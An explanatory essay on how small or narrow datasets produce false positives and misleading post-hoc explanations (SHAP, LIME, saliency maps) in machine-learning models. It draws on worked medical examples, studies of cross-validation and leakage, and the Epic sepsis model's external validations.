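# False positives and oversimplified explanations from machine learning on limited data

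## What a post-hoc explanation is and what counts as limited data

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to past examples so that it can predict outcomes for new cases. Many accurate models combine their inputs in ways too complicated for a person to follow, so researchers have built separate methods for explaining a trained model's output. An explanation produced this way is called a post-hoc explanation. Too few examples, or examples from too narrow a source, can make both the model and the explanation unreliable. The model may learn a pattern that exists only in its training data. The explanation may then present that pattern as a convincing reason for the output, or leave out so much of what the model computes that it misleads the reader.

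People wanted programs to explain their reasoning before the current tools existed. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) notes that MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that people now deal with a complex model by adding another complex algorithm. The added algorithm has its own settings and approximations, so it can introduce errors of its own.

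Medical models are often built on data from a few hundred patients. *Etiological study of pulmonary infections following solid organ transplantation* used 328 cases for its risk model. It trained the model on 262 of them, of which 72 had poor outcomes. A hypothetical hospital trains a similar model on 300 patients, 60 of whom deteriorated. For each patient, it records a few dozen features (input variables), including age, blood pressure and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissue lacks oxygen. The model estimates a new patient's risk of deteriorating at 60 per cent, and an explanation method attributes most of that figure to lactate and age. A doctor reads the estimate and the explanation, then decides whether to move the patient to intensive care.

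According to *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024), a post-hoc explanation works only if the model predicts accurately, the method describes the model faithfully and in a form that meets the reader's needs, and the reader understands the result and uses it properly. Failures at different steps can also combine, and a doctor who sees an odd explanation cannot easily tell which step failed.

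### Forms of explanation and the case for them

The most common form of post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its part in a prediction. SHAP, a family of attribution methods, uses a formula from game theory to divide the prediction among the features. A saliency map shows attribution scores on an image, for example by marking the pixels of a chest X-ray that scored as important. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, fitted to imitate a complex model and used to explain it. LIME fits a surrogate for one prediction at a time, using the complex model's outputs for inputs near that case. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a rejected borrower learns that an income above $3,000 would have meant approval.

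Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observe that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that complex models, which people can't understand directly, often predict better on large datasets. A simpler "explanation model" that approximates the complex one would let users keep the accuracy and still see some of the reasons for its predictions. Lundberg and Lee expect this to support appropriate trust, show developers how to improve the model, and help people understand the process behind the data.

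The most concrete hope for post-hoc explanations is that they help people detect errors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from LIME's developers in which a model predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can then judge whether to believe the prediction. The paper also cites a case in which explanation methods helped researchers discover that a watermark in the images revealed the answer. This case is good evidence that explanations can help detect errors, partly because anyone could check the images.

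Accountability means being able to establish whether a decision met the proper standards and to hold someone responsible if it did not. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state its "principal reasons", and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to generate these statements with attribution methods. Discovery is a more ambitious aim. A disease might depend on a combination of genes that classical statistics would miss but a model could use, and the explanation would then point researchers to those genes. Haufe and colleagues set out these purposes to argue that current methods do not reliably serve them.

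### The Shapley value by hand

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players who took part. SHAP treats the features as players and the prediction as the proceeds. The score of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all *d* features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's prediction when only the features in *S* are available. The bracket holds the change in the prediction when *i* joins the group. The fraction in front of it, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* when the features arrive in random order. The score is therefore a feature's average contribution over all possible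 orders of arrival.

Take a cut-down hospital model with two yes-or-no features: *A* is 1 for a patient over 65, and *L* is 1 for raised lactate.

$$\text{risk} = 0.10 + 0.10A + 0.20L + 0.20AL$$

An older patient with raised lactate has a predicted risk of 0.60. To work out *v*, the method needs a stand-in value for any feature missing from the group, and it takes one from a reference patient, here a younger person with normal lactate. The prediction is then 0.10 with neither feature available, 0.20 with age alone, 0.30 with lactate alone and 0.60 with both. With two features every weight in the formula is one half, so

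$$\phi_A = \tfrac12(0.20-0.10) + \tfrac12(0.60-0.30) = 0.20$$

$$\phi_L = \tfrac12(0.30-0.10) + \tfrac12(0.60-0.20) = 0.30$$

The scores add up to 0.50, the whole gap between this patient and the reference patient. The model adds 0.20 only when old age and raised lactate occur together. The formula splits that amount equally between the two scores, so a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell that there was a joint effect.

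If the reference patient is instead over 65 with normal lactate, age no longer distinguishes the two people. Its score drops to 0 and lactate's score becomes 0.40, even though the model and the patient being explained are the same. Sarpong and Commey show the same dependence on the reference in a model that multiplies two features. They do not regard either set of scores as an error, because each is based on a different comparison. A doctor who sees "age: 0" without knowing the comparison could easily conclude that the model ignores age.

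### How data can be limited

Data are most obviously limited when there are too few cases. In *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) reviewed 119 studies from July 2020 that had built clinical models using logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. For 94 of the studies, they could calculate the minimum sample needed to estimate the average risk to within 5 percentage points and keep overfitting (the fitting of accidents in the training data) small. Sixty-nine of the 94, or 73 per cent, fell short. In one worked example, with 19 candidate predictors and an outcome that affects 18.5 per cent of patients, the minimum was 488 patients, 91 of them with the outcome, which the imagined hospital would not meet.

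The number of cases needed depends on the number of features recorded for each case. Medical statisticians use a ratio called events per variable, where an event is a patient who had the outcome. The transplant developers divided their 72 events by the 11 predictors in the final model and got about 6.5, which they described as below the customary 10 but above a minimum of 5. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for reviewers, counts every candidate predictor, including those the developers later dropped. This count is better because each dropped candidate was another chance to mistake a coincidence for a signal. If the developers had started with 40 candidates, the ratio would have been 1.8. Dhiman and colleagues find no good rationale for the customary 10, and *Prediction models for child and adolescent mental health*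 notes that machine-learning methods may need more than 200 events per variable.

A large dataset can also contain few examples of the outcome being predicted. Ten thousand records with 30 deaths are a small sample for predicting death. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* found a median of 647 patients but only 195 events per model, and the lowest event count in the review was seven.

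A large dataset from a single source is still narrow. Ten thousand patients from one hospital are scanned on the same machines, admitted under the same rules and drawn from the same local population. Adding ten thousand more from that hospital would not show which patterns hold elsewhere. Dhiman and colleagues reviewed 119 studies, of which 100 had no external validation, meaning they did not test their models on patients from outside the development data.

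An explanation method can also have too little data, even when the model was trained on millions of cases. SHAP software usually averages over a set of reference patients. If it uses ten, all with normal lactate and five of them over 65, the age score in the example above is 0.10. If seven of the ten are over 65, the score falls to 0.06. The software also samples the orders in which features are added, because an exact calculation needs a prediction for every possible group of features, and 20 features form more than a million groups. Martens and colleagues warn that two SHAP runs on the same model and data can identify different features as important when only the random seed differs.

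### False alarms and false-positive attributions

A false alarm is a positive prediction for a negative case, such as when a model flags a patient who would have recovered on the ward. The hospital can count these errors once it knows what happened to its patients, at least where the alarm did not change the treatment. An explanation has no comparable outcome to check against. A false-positive attribution gives importance to a feature that is irrelevant to the claim someone uses the explanation to support, so the same attribution can be a false positive for one claim but not another.

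In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. They used survey data on 25,535 people and deliberately left out body mass index. One version of the Shapley calculation fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, and it gave body mass index a score of zero. Another version fills them in with values expected from the known features. It gave body mass index some of the credit because the index correlates with features that the model does use. That credit is a false positive as a claim about the model, though it may be a sensible clue to who is at risk.

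Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two versions should depend on what the explanation is for. When they changed loan applicants' features in the order of the features' scores, using the scores from the version tied to the model lowered the predicted risk of default much further. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the version tied to the data identified more of those 40 genes.

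Small samples often produce the reverse of the body-mass case. Suppose that weekend admissions among the hospital's 300 patients went badly by chance, and that a linear model gave weekend admission a positive weight *w*. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score is *w*(*x* − *E*[*x*]), the weight times the patient's difference from the average. The explanation therefore correctly describes the model's reliance on weekend admission. But it is false as a statement about patients, and a better explanation method would not correct it, because the error is in the model's weight. Choosing the version tied to the data would not help much either, because the same chance pattern is in those 300 records.

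Claims about causes need more support. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution scores describe associations and do not predict what would happen if someone changed the feature in reality. Martens and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions a loan applicant might ask: "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". Haufe and colleagues add that many methods assign importance to suppressor variables, which are features unrelated to the outcome that improve prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

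### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader and faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two. They add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to understand a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending.

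People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They can only judge whether it agrees with their expectations, so plausibility is a bad test in just the situations where an explanation would be most useful. If the hospital's model relies on weekend admission, the doctor will find an unfaithful explanation that names lactate more plausible than a faithful one.

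Defenders of plausibility say that plausible explanations are easier to understand and suggest that a model has learned what experts know. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023; XAI is short for explainable AI) accepts that plausible explanations can improve understanding and trust in a single decision, but argues that some wrong predictions will always come with plausible reasons, and that choosing methods for their plausibility makes such cases more common. Of 181 papers that proposed an explanation method and tested it quantitatively, 68 used plausibility as a criterion, more than used any other.

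Explanations can improve users' performance without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but none of the highlights would explain how the model reached its answers.

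Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested what happens when developers train a model to give plausible explanations. They pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and added shortcuts, which are cues, such as a coloured square, that predict the label in training but have no meaningful connection with the task. Training that pushed the saliency map towards the outline of the garment raised agreement with that outline by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points on average, and more plausible maps were not reliably more faithful. Altering the training images, for example by showing the garment alone, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The images were artificial, but this meant the experimenters knew which pixels were relevant, which hospitals seldom know about their own images.

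Explanations should be faithful to the model, but faithfulness is hard to measure. One common test keeps only the features the explanation names and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another removes those features and checks whether the prediction changes. Suppose a model flags any patient with either high lactate or low blood pressure. For a patient with both, an explanation that names only lactate passes the first test but fails the second, because low blood pressure still triggers the flag. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Jacovi and Goldberg had already abandoned strict faithfulness as a standard, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and kind of input.

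## How small samples produce chance patterns and false alarms

An explanation that is faithful to a model reflects whatever the model has learned, including coincidences. Small datasets contain many coincidences, and researchers find more of them as they record more features.

### Chance correlations among many features

Suppose researchers measure 1,000 features in each of 50 patients, and no feature is related to the outcome. They test each feature for a correlation with the outcome at the 5 per cent level, a threshold that an irrelevant feature passes by chance one time in 20. On average, 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 features will pass. If the features vary independently, the count will usually lie between about 36 and 64.

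Some of these correlations will look strong. The correlation coefficient *r* runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. With 50 patients, the *r* of an irrelevant feature scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√49, or about 0.14, and a feature passes the test if its *r* is beyond roughly 0.28 in either direction. The strongest of the 1,000 will typically reach about 0.46. Many medical researchers would be glad to find a blood marker with that correlation, because it would seem to account for about a fifth of the variation in the outcome (0.46² ≈ 0.21), but it would account for none of the variation in new patients.

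Recruiting more patients weakens the chance correlations but does not reduce the number that pass the test. With 500 patients, about 50 of the 1,000 features would still pass, because the test lets through about 5 per cent of irrelevant features at any sample size. But the correlation needed to pass would fall to about 0.09, and the strongest chance correlation to about 0.15. Recording fewer features reduces the number that pass. If the imagined hospital recorded 40 irrelevant features for its 300 patients, it should expect two to pass. Corrections for multiple tests also reduce the number, but many machine-learning methods choose features without any significance test to correct.

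Suppose the researchers keep the ten strongest features and fit a linear model to the 50 patients. The model gives these features substantial weight because they help predict the outcome in those patients, and the ten coincidences together fit the data better than any one alone. As with weekend admission, a feature attribution would correctly show that the model relies on them, and their scores would look just like scores for real risk factors. A doctor could probably think of a biological reason for several of these features.

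### Why a small test may not reveal the error

Researchers usually guard against this by testing the model on new patients. A coincidence among 50 patients is unlikely to recur in others, so a model that has learned only coincidences should do no better than guessing on the new group. This works if the test group is large and was not used at any stage of building the model, but small studies often meet neither condition.

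Researchers with few patients usually rely on cross-validation. They divide the data into parts called folds, train the model on all but one fold, test it on the fold they left out, and repeat until every fold has served as the test. The average result estimates how accurate the model will be on new cases. To see how far this estimate can stray, Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated classifiers with a true accuracy of 75 per cent and compared the cross-validated figure with the result on 10,000 new cases. He combined the simulations with results from brain-imaging data to give rough margins of error for a yes-or-no prediction:

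| Cases in the dataset | Margin of error in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 percentage points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

The estimate has about a 5 per cent chance of being too high by more than the margin, and the same chance of being too low by more than that. Much of this error is unavoidable, because even with a fixed model and independent cases, testing on 100 cases would be like tossing a biased coin 100 times, which gives a margin of about 7 points. The rest comes from differences between training sets and from cases that resemble one another, such as repeated scans of the same person. Varoquaux found a median of 89 cases across 642 brain-imaging studies.

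Researchers often judge the uncertainty of a cross-validated accuracy estimate by how much accuracy varies between folds. But the folds share most of their training data, so their results are not independent, and the usual formula gives error bars that are too narrow. In Varoquaux's simulations, the error bars were at best 0.7 times the correct width.

Wide margins of error do more harm when researchers try several analyses and report the best. Varoquaux took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the two labels in every other session, so no method should have beaten 50 per cent. He then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, the accuracies ranged from 44 to 52 per cent. With six sessions the best variant reached 57 per cent, and with four it reached 71 per cent. A researcher with four sessions could have reported 71 per cent as a discovery,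 and an explanation of the best model would have pointed to particular brain regions.

### Features selected before the split

In the 50-patient example, the researchers chose their ten features by looking at all the patients. If they cross-validate the finished model, each test patient's data has already influenced the choice of features. The coincidences therefore hold in the test fold too, so the model appears to work.

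In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) measured this effect on random noise. They generated datasets of 20 to 1,000 cases, with 50 random features per case, and split the cases evenly between two labels, so an unbiased test should have given about 50 per cent accuracy. When they selected features and tuned the model's settings on all the data before cross-validating, the measured accuracy was well above 50 per cent in small samples and still above it with 1,000 cases. Nested cross-validation, which repeats the selection and tuning within each training portion, gave results close to 50 per cent at every sample size. Setting some cases aside at the start and using them only once, for the final test, gave similar results.

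Selecting features on all the data caused most of the bias. When Vabalas and colleagues nested the tuning but selected features on all the data, accuracy was above chance at every sample size. When they nested the selection but tuned on all the data, the bias was much smaller, and with logistic regression it almost disappeared. They warn that tuning could matter more in models that depend less on feature selection. The bias also grew with the number of features per case, which they tested up to 20, the same ratio as in the 50-patient example.

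They also tried data with a real signal, in which ten of the 50 features differed slightly between the two groups. Under nested cross-validation, accuracy rose with sample size until it levelled off at about 77 per cent, at around 700 cases. The faulty procedure often gave an accuracy of 100 per cent with fewer than 60 cases, even though models trained on so few cases were the least accurate.

Published research shows a similar pattern. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, with a median of 80 participants. Reported accuracy fell as samples grew, with a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of sample size. Faulty testing may not be the only cause. Varoquaux found the same decline in brain imaging and points out that journals tend to publish the lucky results of small studies, and that larger studies often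 include more varied patients, who are harder to classify.

Nested cross-validation removes the bias from accuracy estimates, so they are right on average over many studies. The margin of error remains, and the estimate from a single study of 100 patients can still be off by 10 percentage points.

### Leakage

Selecting features on all the data is one form of leakage, in which a flaw in how researchers collect, sample or prepare data creates a relationship between features and outcome that will not exist when the model is used. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers that reported such errors in 294 studies across 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on their project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. They describe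 their original count as a lower bound because most of the reviews examined only each paper's text, not its code. The total does not show what share of all research has the problem, but some reviews give a share for their own field. One found that 23 of 41 genomics papers selected features on the training and test data together.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. In some, the same information appears in both the training and test data, for example when tissue images from one patient end up in both sets. In another, the model uses a feature that would not be available when it has to make its prediction. In one study, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. An attribution method would rank drug use among the most important features, and a reader might take this as a sign that the model had learned something about medicine.

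They also count an unrepresentative test set as leakage. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its test was easier than diagnosis in a clinic would be. Other researchers would call this a problem of generalisation, and the broad definition increases the total. The justification for including such cases is that the effect is the same, since the reported accuracy is too high for the population the claim covers.

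Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed four political-science papers that claimed complex models predict civil war far better than logistic regression. One paper filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two misused a dataset with values already filled in, and the fourth included proxies for the outcome among its features. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. All four papers appeared in leading journals, and readers could not have found the errors without the code and data.

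*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared the effects of these mistakes on 2,047 datasets. It used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Training with several random seeds and reporting the best run raised the AUC by 0.045 on average. Choosing between versions of a model by their test results raised it by 0.040, while using test data to decide when to stop training added only 0.008. Gains of this size would not make a useless model look excellent, but they could easily reverse the order of two similar ones. These figures are averages over many datasets, and the noise experiments suggest that mistakes in a study with 50 patients and 1,000 features could inflate the AUC much more.

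*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) found that published accuracy rose with the severity of leakage, and that studies without leakage reported lower and more varied figures. The review attributes the difference to leakage, but differences between the studies' patients could explain part of it.

### False alarms when the condition is rare

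A small test can leave a model's false-alarm rate (the share of healthy patients it flags) uncertain, even if the test data are properly separated from the training data. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 60 patients who stayed well, and the model flags none of them. The true false-alarm rate could still be close to 5 per cent. If the rate is *f*, the probability of 60 correct results in a row is (1 − *f*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *f* is 0.049, so at 95 per cent confidence the test rules out only rates above about 4.9 per cent. Dividing three by the number of healthy patients gives a quick approximation of this limit, which here is 3/60, or 5 per cent.

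Even a model with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when few people have the condition. If 100 of 10,000 people are ill, a model that catches 90 per cent of the ill and has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent will correctly flag 90 people. It will also flag 495 of the 9,900 healthy people. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, will be correct.

This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV. If *p* is the proportion of people who are ill, *s* the proportion of ill people whom the model catches (its sensitivity) and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

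$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The probability that a flagged person is ill is the proportion of people who are ill and flagged, divided by the proportion who are flagged, whether ill or healthy. When illness is rare, healthy people outnumber ill people by so much that false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones.

In the hospital's original data, 60 of the 300 patients deteriorated, so *p* was 0.20. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the PPV in that group would be 82 per cent. If the hospital then used the same model on all its admissions, of whom perhaps 1 per cent deteriorate, the PPV would fall to 15 per cent. For half the alarms to be correct at that base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9 per cent. To demonstrate a rate that low, the hospital would need to test the model on about 330 healthy patients without a false alarm.

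The explanations shown with the alarms do not reveal the base rate either. They list raised lactate and old age for both the 495 healthy people and the 90 ill ones, because those features raised the model's score in both groups.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use medical-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which (7 per cent) involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

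The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Of its alerts, 843 were correct and 6,128 were false alarms, a PPV of 12 per cent. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, doctors would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis.

These false alarms came from a low base rate and from a model that transferred poorly to new patients and a stricter definition of sepsis. A small training set alone does not explain them. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The formula shows that both the base rate and the poor transfer mattered. The model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and flagged 17 per cent of the other stays. If half the patients had had sepsis, about two-thirds of the alerts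 would have been correct at those rates. A model that had kept its advertised accuracy would also have caught more cases for the same number of false alarms.

The training data were large but narrow. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that they came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

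The first version also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. These orders resemble the blood-pressure drugs in Kapoor and Narayanan's example, since a doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection. In 2024, another Michigan team tested the model on data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests. The model was no more accurate than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. An explanation that cited the antibiotics would have described the model accurately but told doctors only what they already suspected.

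Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. It also said they had skipped the adjustment that each hospital should make before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, and cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina in which the system was associated with lower sepsis mortality.

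The point about thresholds is fair for the number of false alarms, but it does not explain the low AUC, which takes account of every possible threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more than the 67 per cent of cases that the model already missed. In a later evaluation, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a false-alarm rate of only 4.7 per cent in two county emergency departments, but the model caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases there. Of its alerts, 7.6 per cent were correct.

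Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed its use in 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had adjusted it to local data. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases:

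| Health system | Visits with sepsis | False-alarm rate | AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 12% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the first version, whose PPV was between 7 and 14 per cent when it caught the same share of cases. But at least 74 per cent of the new version's alerts were still false. MetroHealth had the highest AUC and the lowest false-alarm rate, yet its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon and the model had performed just as well, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct.

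The results support Epic's advice to set thresholds locally. Catching 60 per cent of cases took a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. The results may also overstate the model's performance somewhat. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, which removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases in Michigan. Clinicians also saw the alerts, which could have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that formed part of the study's definition of sepsis. An alert could therefore have contributed to the diagnosis that was then counted as confirming it, although sepsis rates at the four sites did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

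## Why equally accurate models give different explanations

Developers usually judge a model by how well it predicts, but many models can predict equally well while relying on different features. A faithful explanation method will then give different reasons for the same prediction, depending on which model the developers happened to train.

### The Rashomon set

Statisticians call the models that fit the same data almost equally well a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of a crime. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, write it as

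$$R(F, f^*, \epsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

where *F* is the class of models under consideration, *L(f)* is the average error of model *f*, *f\** is the best model in the class, and *ε* is the extra error the researcher will tolerate. (Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks face a similar problem when several internal descriptions fit the same behaviour.)

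Suppose the hospital predicts how severe a patient's illness will be the next day from two blood measurements, lactate and base deficit, which both rise as acid builds up. The two have a correlation of 0.9, and each is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the two actually matter equally, so that severity is half of lactate plus half of base deficit, plus random variation with a variance of 1 that no model can predict.

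Model A gives lactate a weight of 0.8 and base deficit a weight of 0.2, and model B reverses the weights. The best possible model weights the two equally and has an average squared error of 1. Model A's predictions differ from the best model's by 0.3 times the difference between the two measurements. Because the standardized measurements have a correlation of 0.9, that difference has a variance of 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. Models A and B therefore each have an extra error of 0.3² × 0.2 = 0.018. If the hospital tolerates an extra error of 0.02, both models belong to the Rashomon set, as does every model that gives lactate between 18 and 82 per cent of the total weight. If the measurements were uncorrelated, the range would be only 40 to 60 per cent.

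SHAP scores in a linear model are proportional to the weights, so over many patients SHAP ranks lactate as four times as important as base deficit in model A, and a quarter as important in model B. Both rankings describe their models correctly but are wrong about patients, because the two measurements matter equally. Accuracy tests could not distinguish A from B, since their expected errors are identical. Even the best model would be hard to identify, because in a test on 300 new patients its advantage of 0.018 would have a standard error of about 0.016.

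More data help to rank two features when one matters more than the other. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for lactate and 0.4 for base deficit, and the hospital estimates them by ordinary linear regression on *n* patients. If *ρ* is the correlation between the measurements, the estimated gap between the weights has a variance of 2/(*n*(1 − *ρ*)). With 300 patients and a correlation of 0.9, its standard deviation is 0.26, larger than the true gap of 0.2, and the hospital would rank the two measurements in the wrong order in about 22 per cent of samples. That figure would fall below 1 per cent with 3,000 patients, or with 300 patients if the measurements were uncorrelated. For ranking these two features, a correlation of 0.9 therefore has the same effect as losing nine-tenths of the patients.

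### What can change a ranking

Most published SHAP rankings describe a whole model. Researchers compute scores for many cases, average their absolute values for each feature, and sort the results. Three things can change such a ranking even when the method stays the same.

- **The training sample.** A different group of patients produces a different model.
- **The random seed.** This number determines the random choices made in training, such as a neural network's starting weights. A new seed can produce a different model from the same patients.
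- **The explanation's own data.** The researcher chooses the reference cases and the cases to explain, and both choices can change the ranking of a fixed model.

Extra computing can reduce the variation in how SHAP describes a fixed model. It cannot make up for patients the hospital never recorded.

### Training on more cases

To measure the effect of sample size, Poiret and colleagues used five public datasets. On each, they compared 17 kinds of model and kept the three that predicted best. They then trained these models on 16, 32, 64 and more cases. At each size they trained each model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the cases each time, and computed SHAP scores on a separate test set.

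They compared the ten explanations of the same model with one another. They also compared each model's explanation with a consensus, the average explanation from all three models at the largest sample size. The table gives the correlation between each kind of agreement and sample size. An asterisk marks a correlation that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Agreement within a model | Agreement with the consensus |
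|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 18,876 | 7 | 0.89* | 0.77* |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 4,240 | 16 | 0.41 | 0.88* |
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 768 | 9 | 0.46 | 0.86* |
| Student | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Explanations from fewer than 128 cases varied widely. On the COMPAS, Framingham and diabetes data, the explanations moved towards the consensus as the samples grew. The paper also says that agreement within models rose significantly on these three datasets, but only the COMPAS result is significant after the paper's own correction. The tests on the other two had little statistical power, so they are weak evidence for or against a rise. Pooling the three models' predictions gave more consistent explanations at large sample sizes on three datasets, but not always at small ones.

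The figure of 128 is not a general minimum. The student data had only 100 cases, but the task was so easy that the models were almost perfect and their explanations agreed from the start.

The most worrying result came from the German credit data, where none of the three models learned to predict who would repay. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was between −0.07 and 0.02. Yet the models' explanations agreed closely at very small sample sizes, and as the samples grew, agreement fell and then rose again. A researcher who checked only whether the explanations agreed would have trusted models that could not predict repayment.

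The design probably makes explanations look more stable than they are. Any two of the ten training sets at a given size shared about 89 per cent of their cases, whereas a second hospital would supply entirely new patients. Agreement with the consensus would also tend to rise as the samples grew, because the consensus came from the largest samples. The rise in agreement shows that the explanations converged, but they could have converged on a pattern peculiar to that dataset.

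### Retraining with a new seed

Even a model trained on plenty of data can change with the random seed. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models with the same settings but different seeds to predict default on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781.

The rankings also looked almost identical. Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.98. The customer's credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four, and a feature marking an eight-month payment delay was always last of the 79. But a feature in the middle, which recorded whether the customer was using revolving credit in August 2005, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Kendall's *W* was still high because it mostly reflects the large gaps between important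 and unimportant features, which a new seed rarely reverses.

Some of the variation would change which features appear in a short list of reasons. The amount the customer paid in September 2005 was among the top four features in only 78 of the 100 models. Lin and Wang warn lenders against relying on a highly ranked feature if its rank is unstable. However, they studied rankings averaged over customers. A lender has to give reasons to one applicant, and the rankings for that applicant could be more or less stable than the average.

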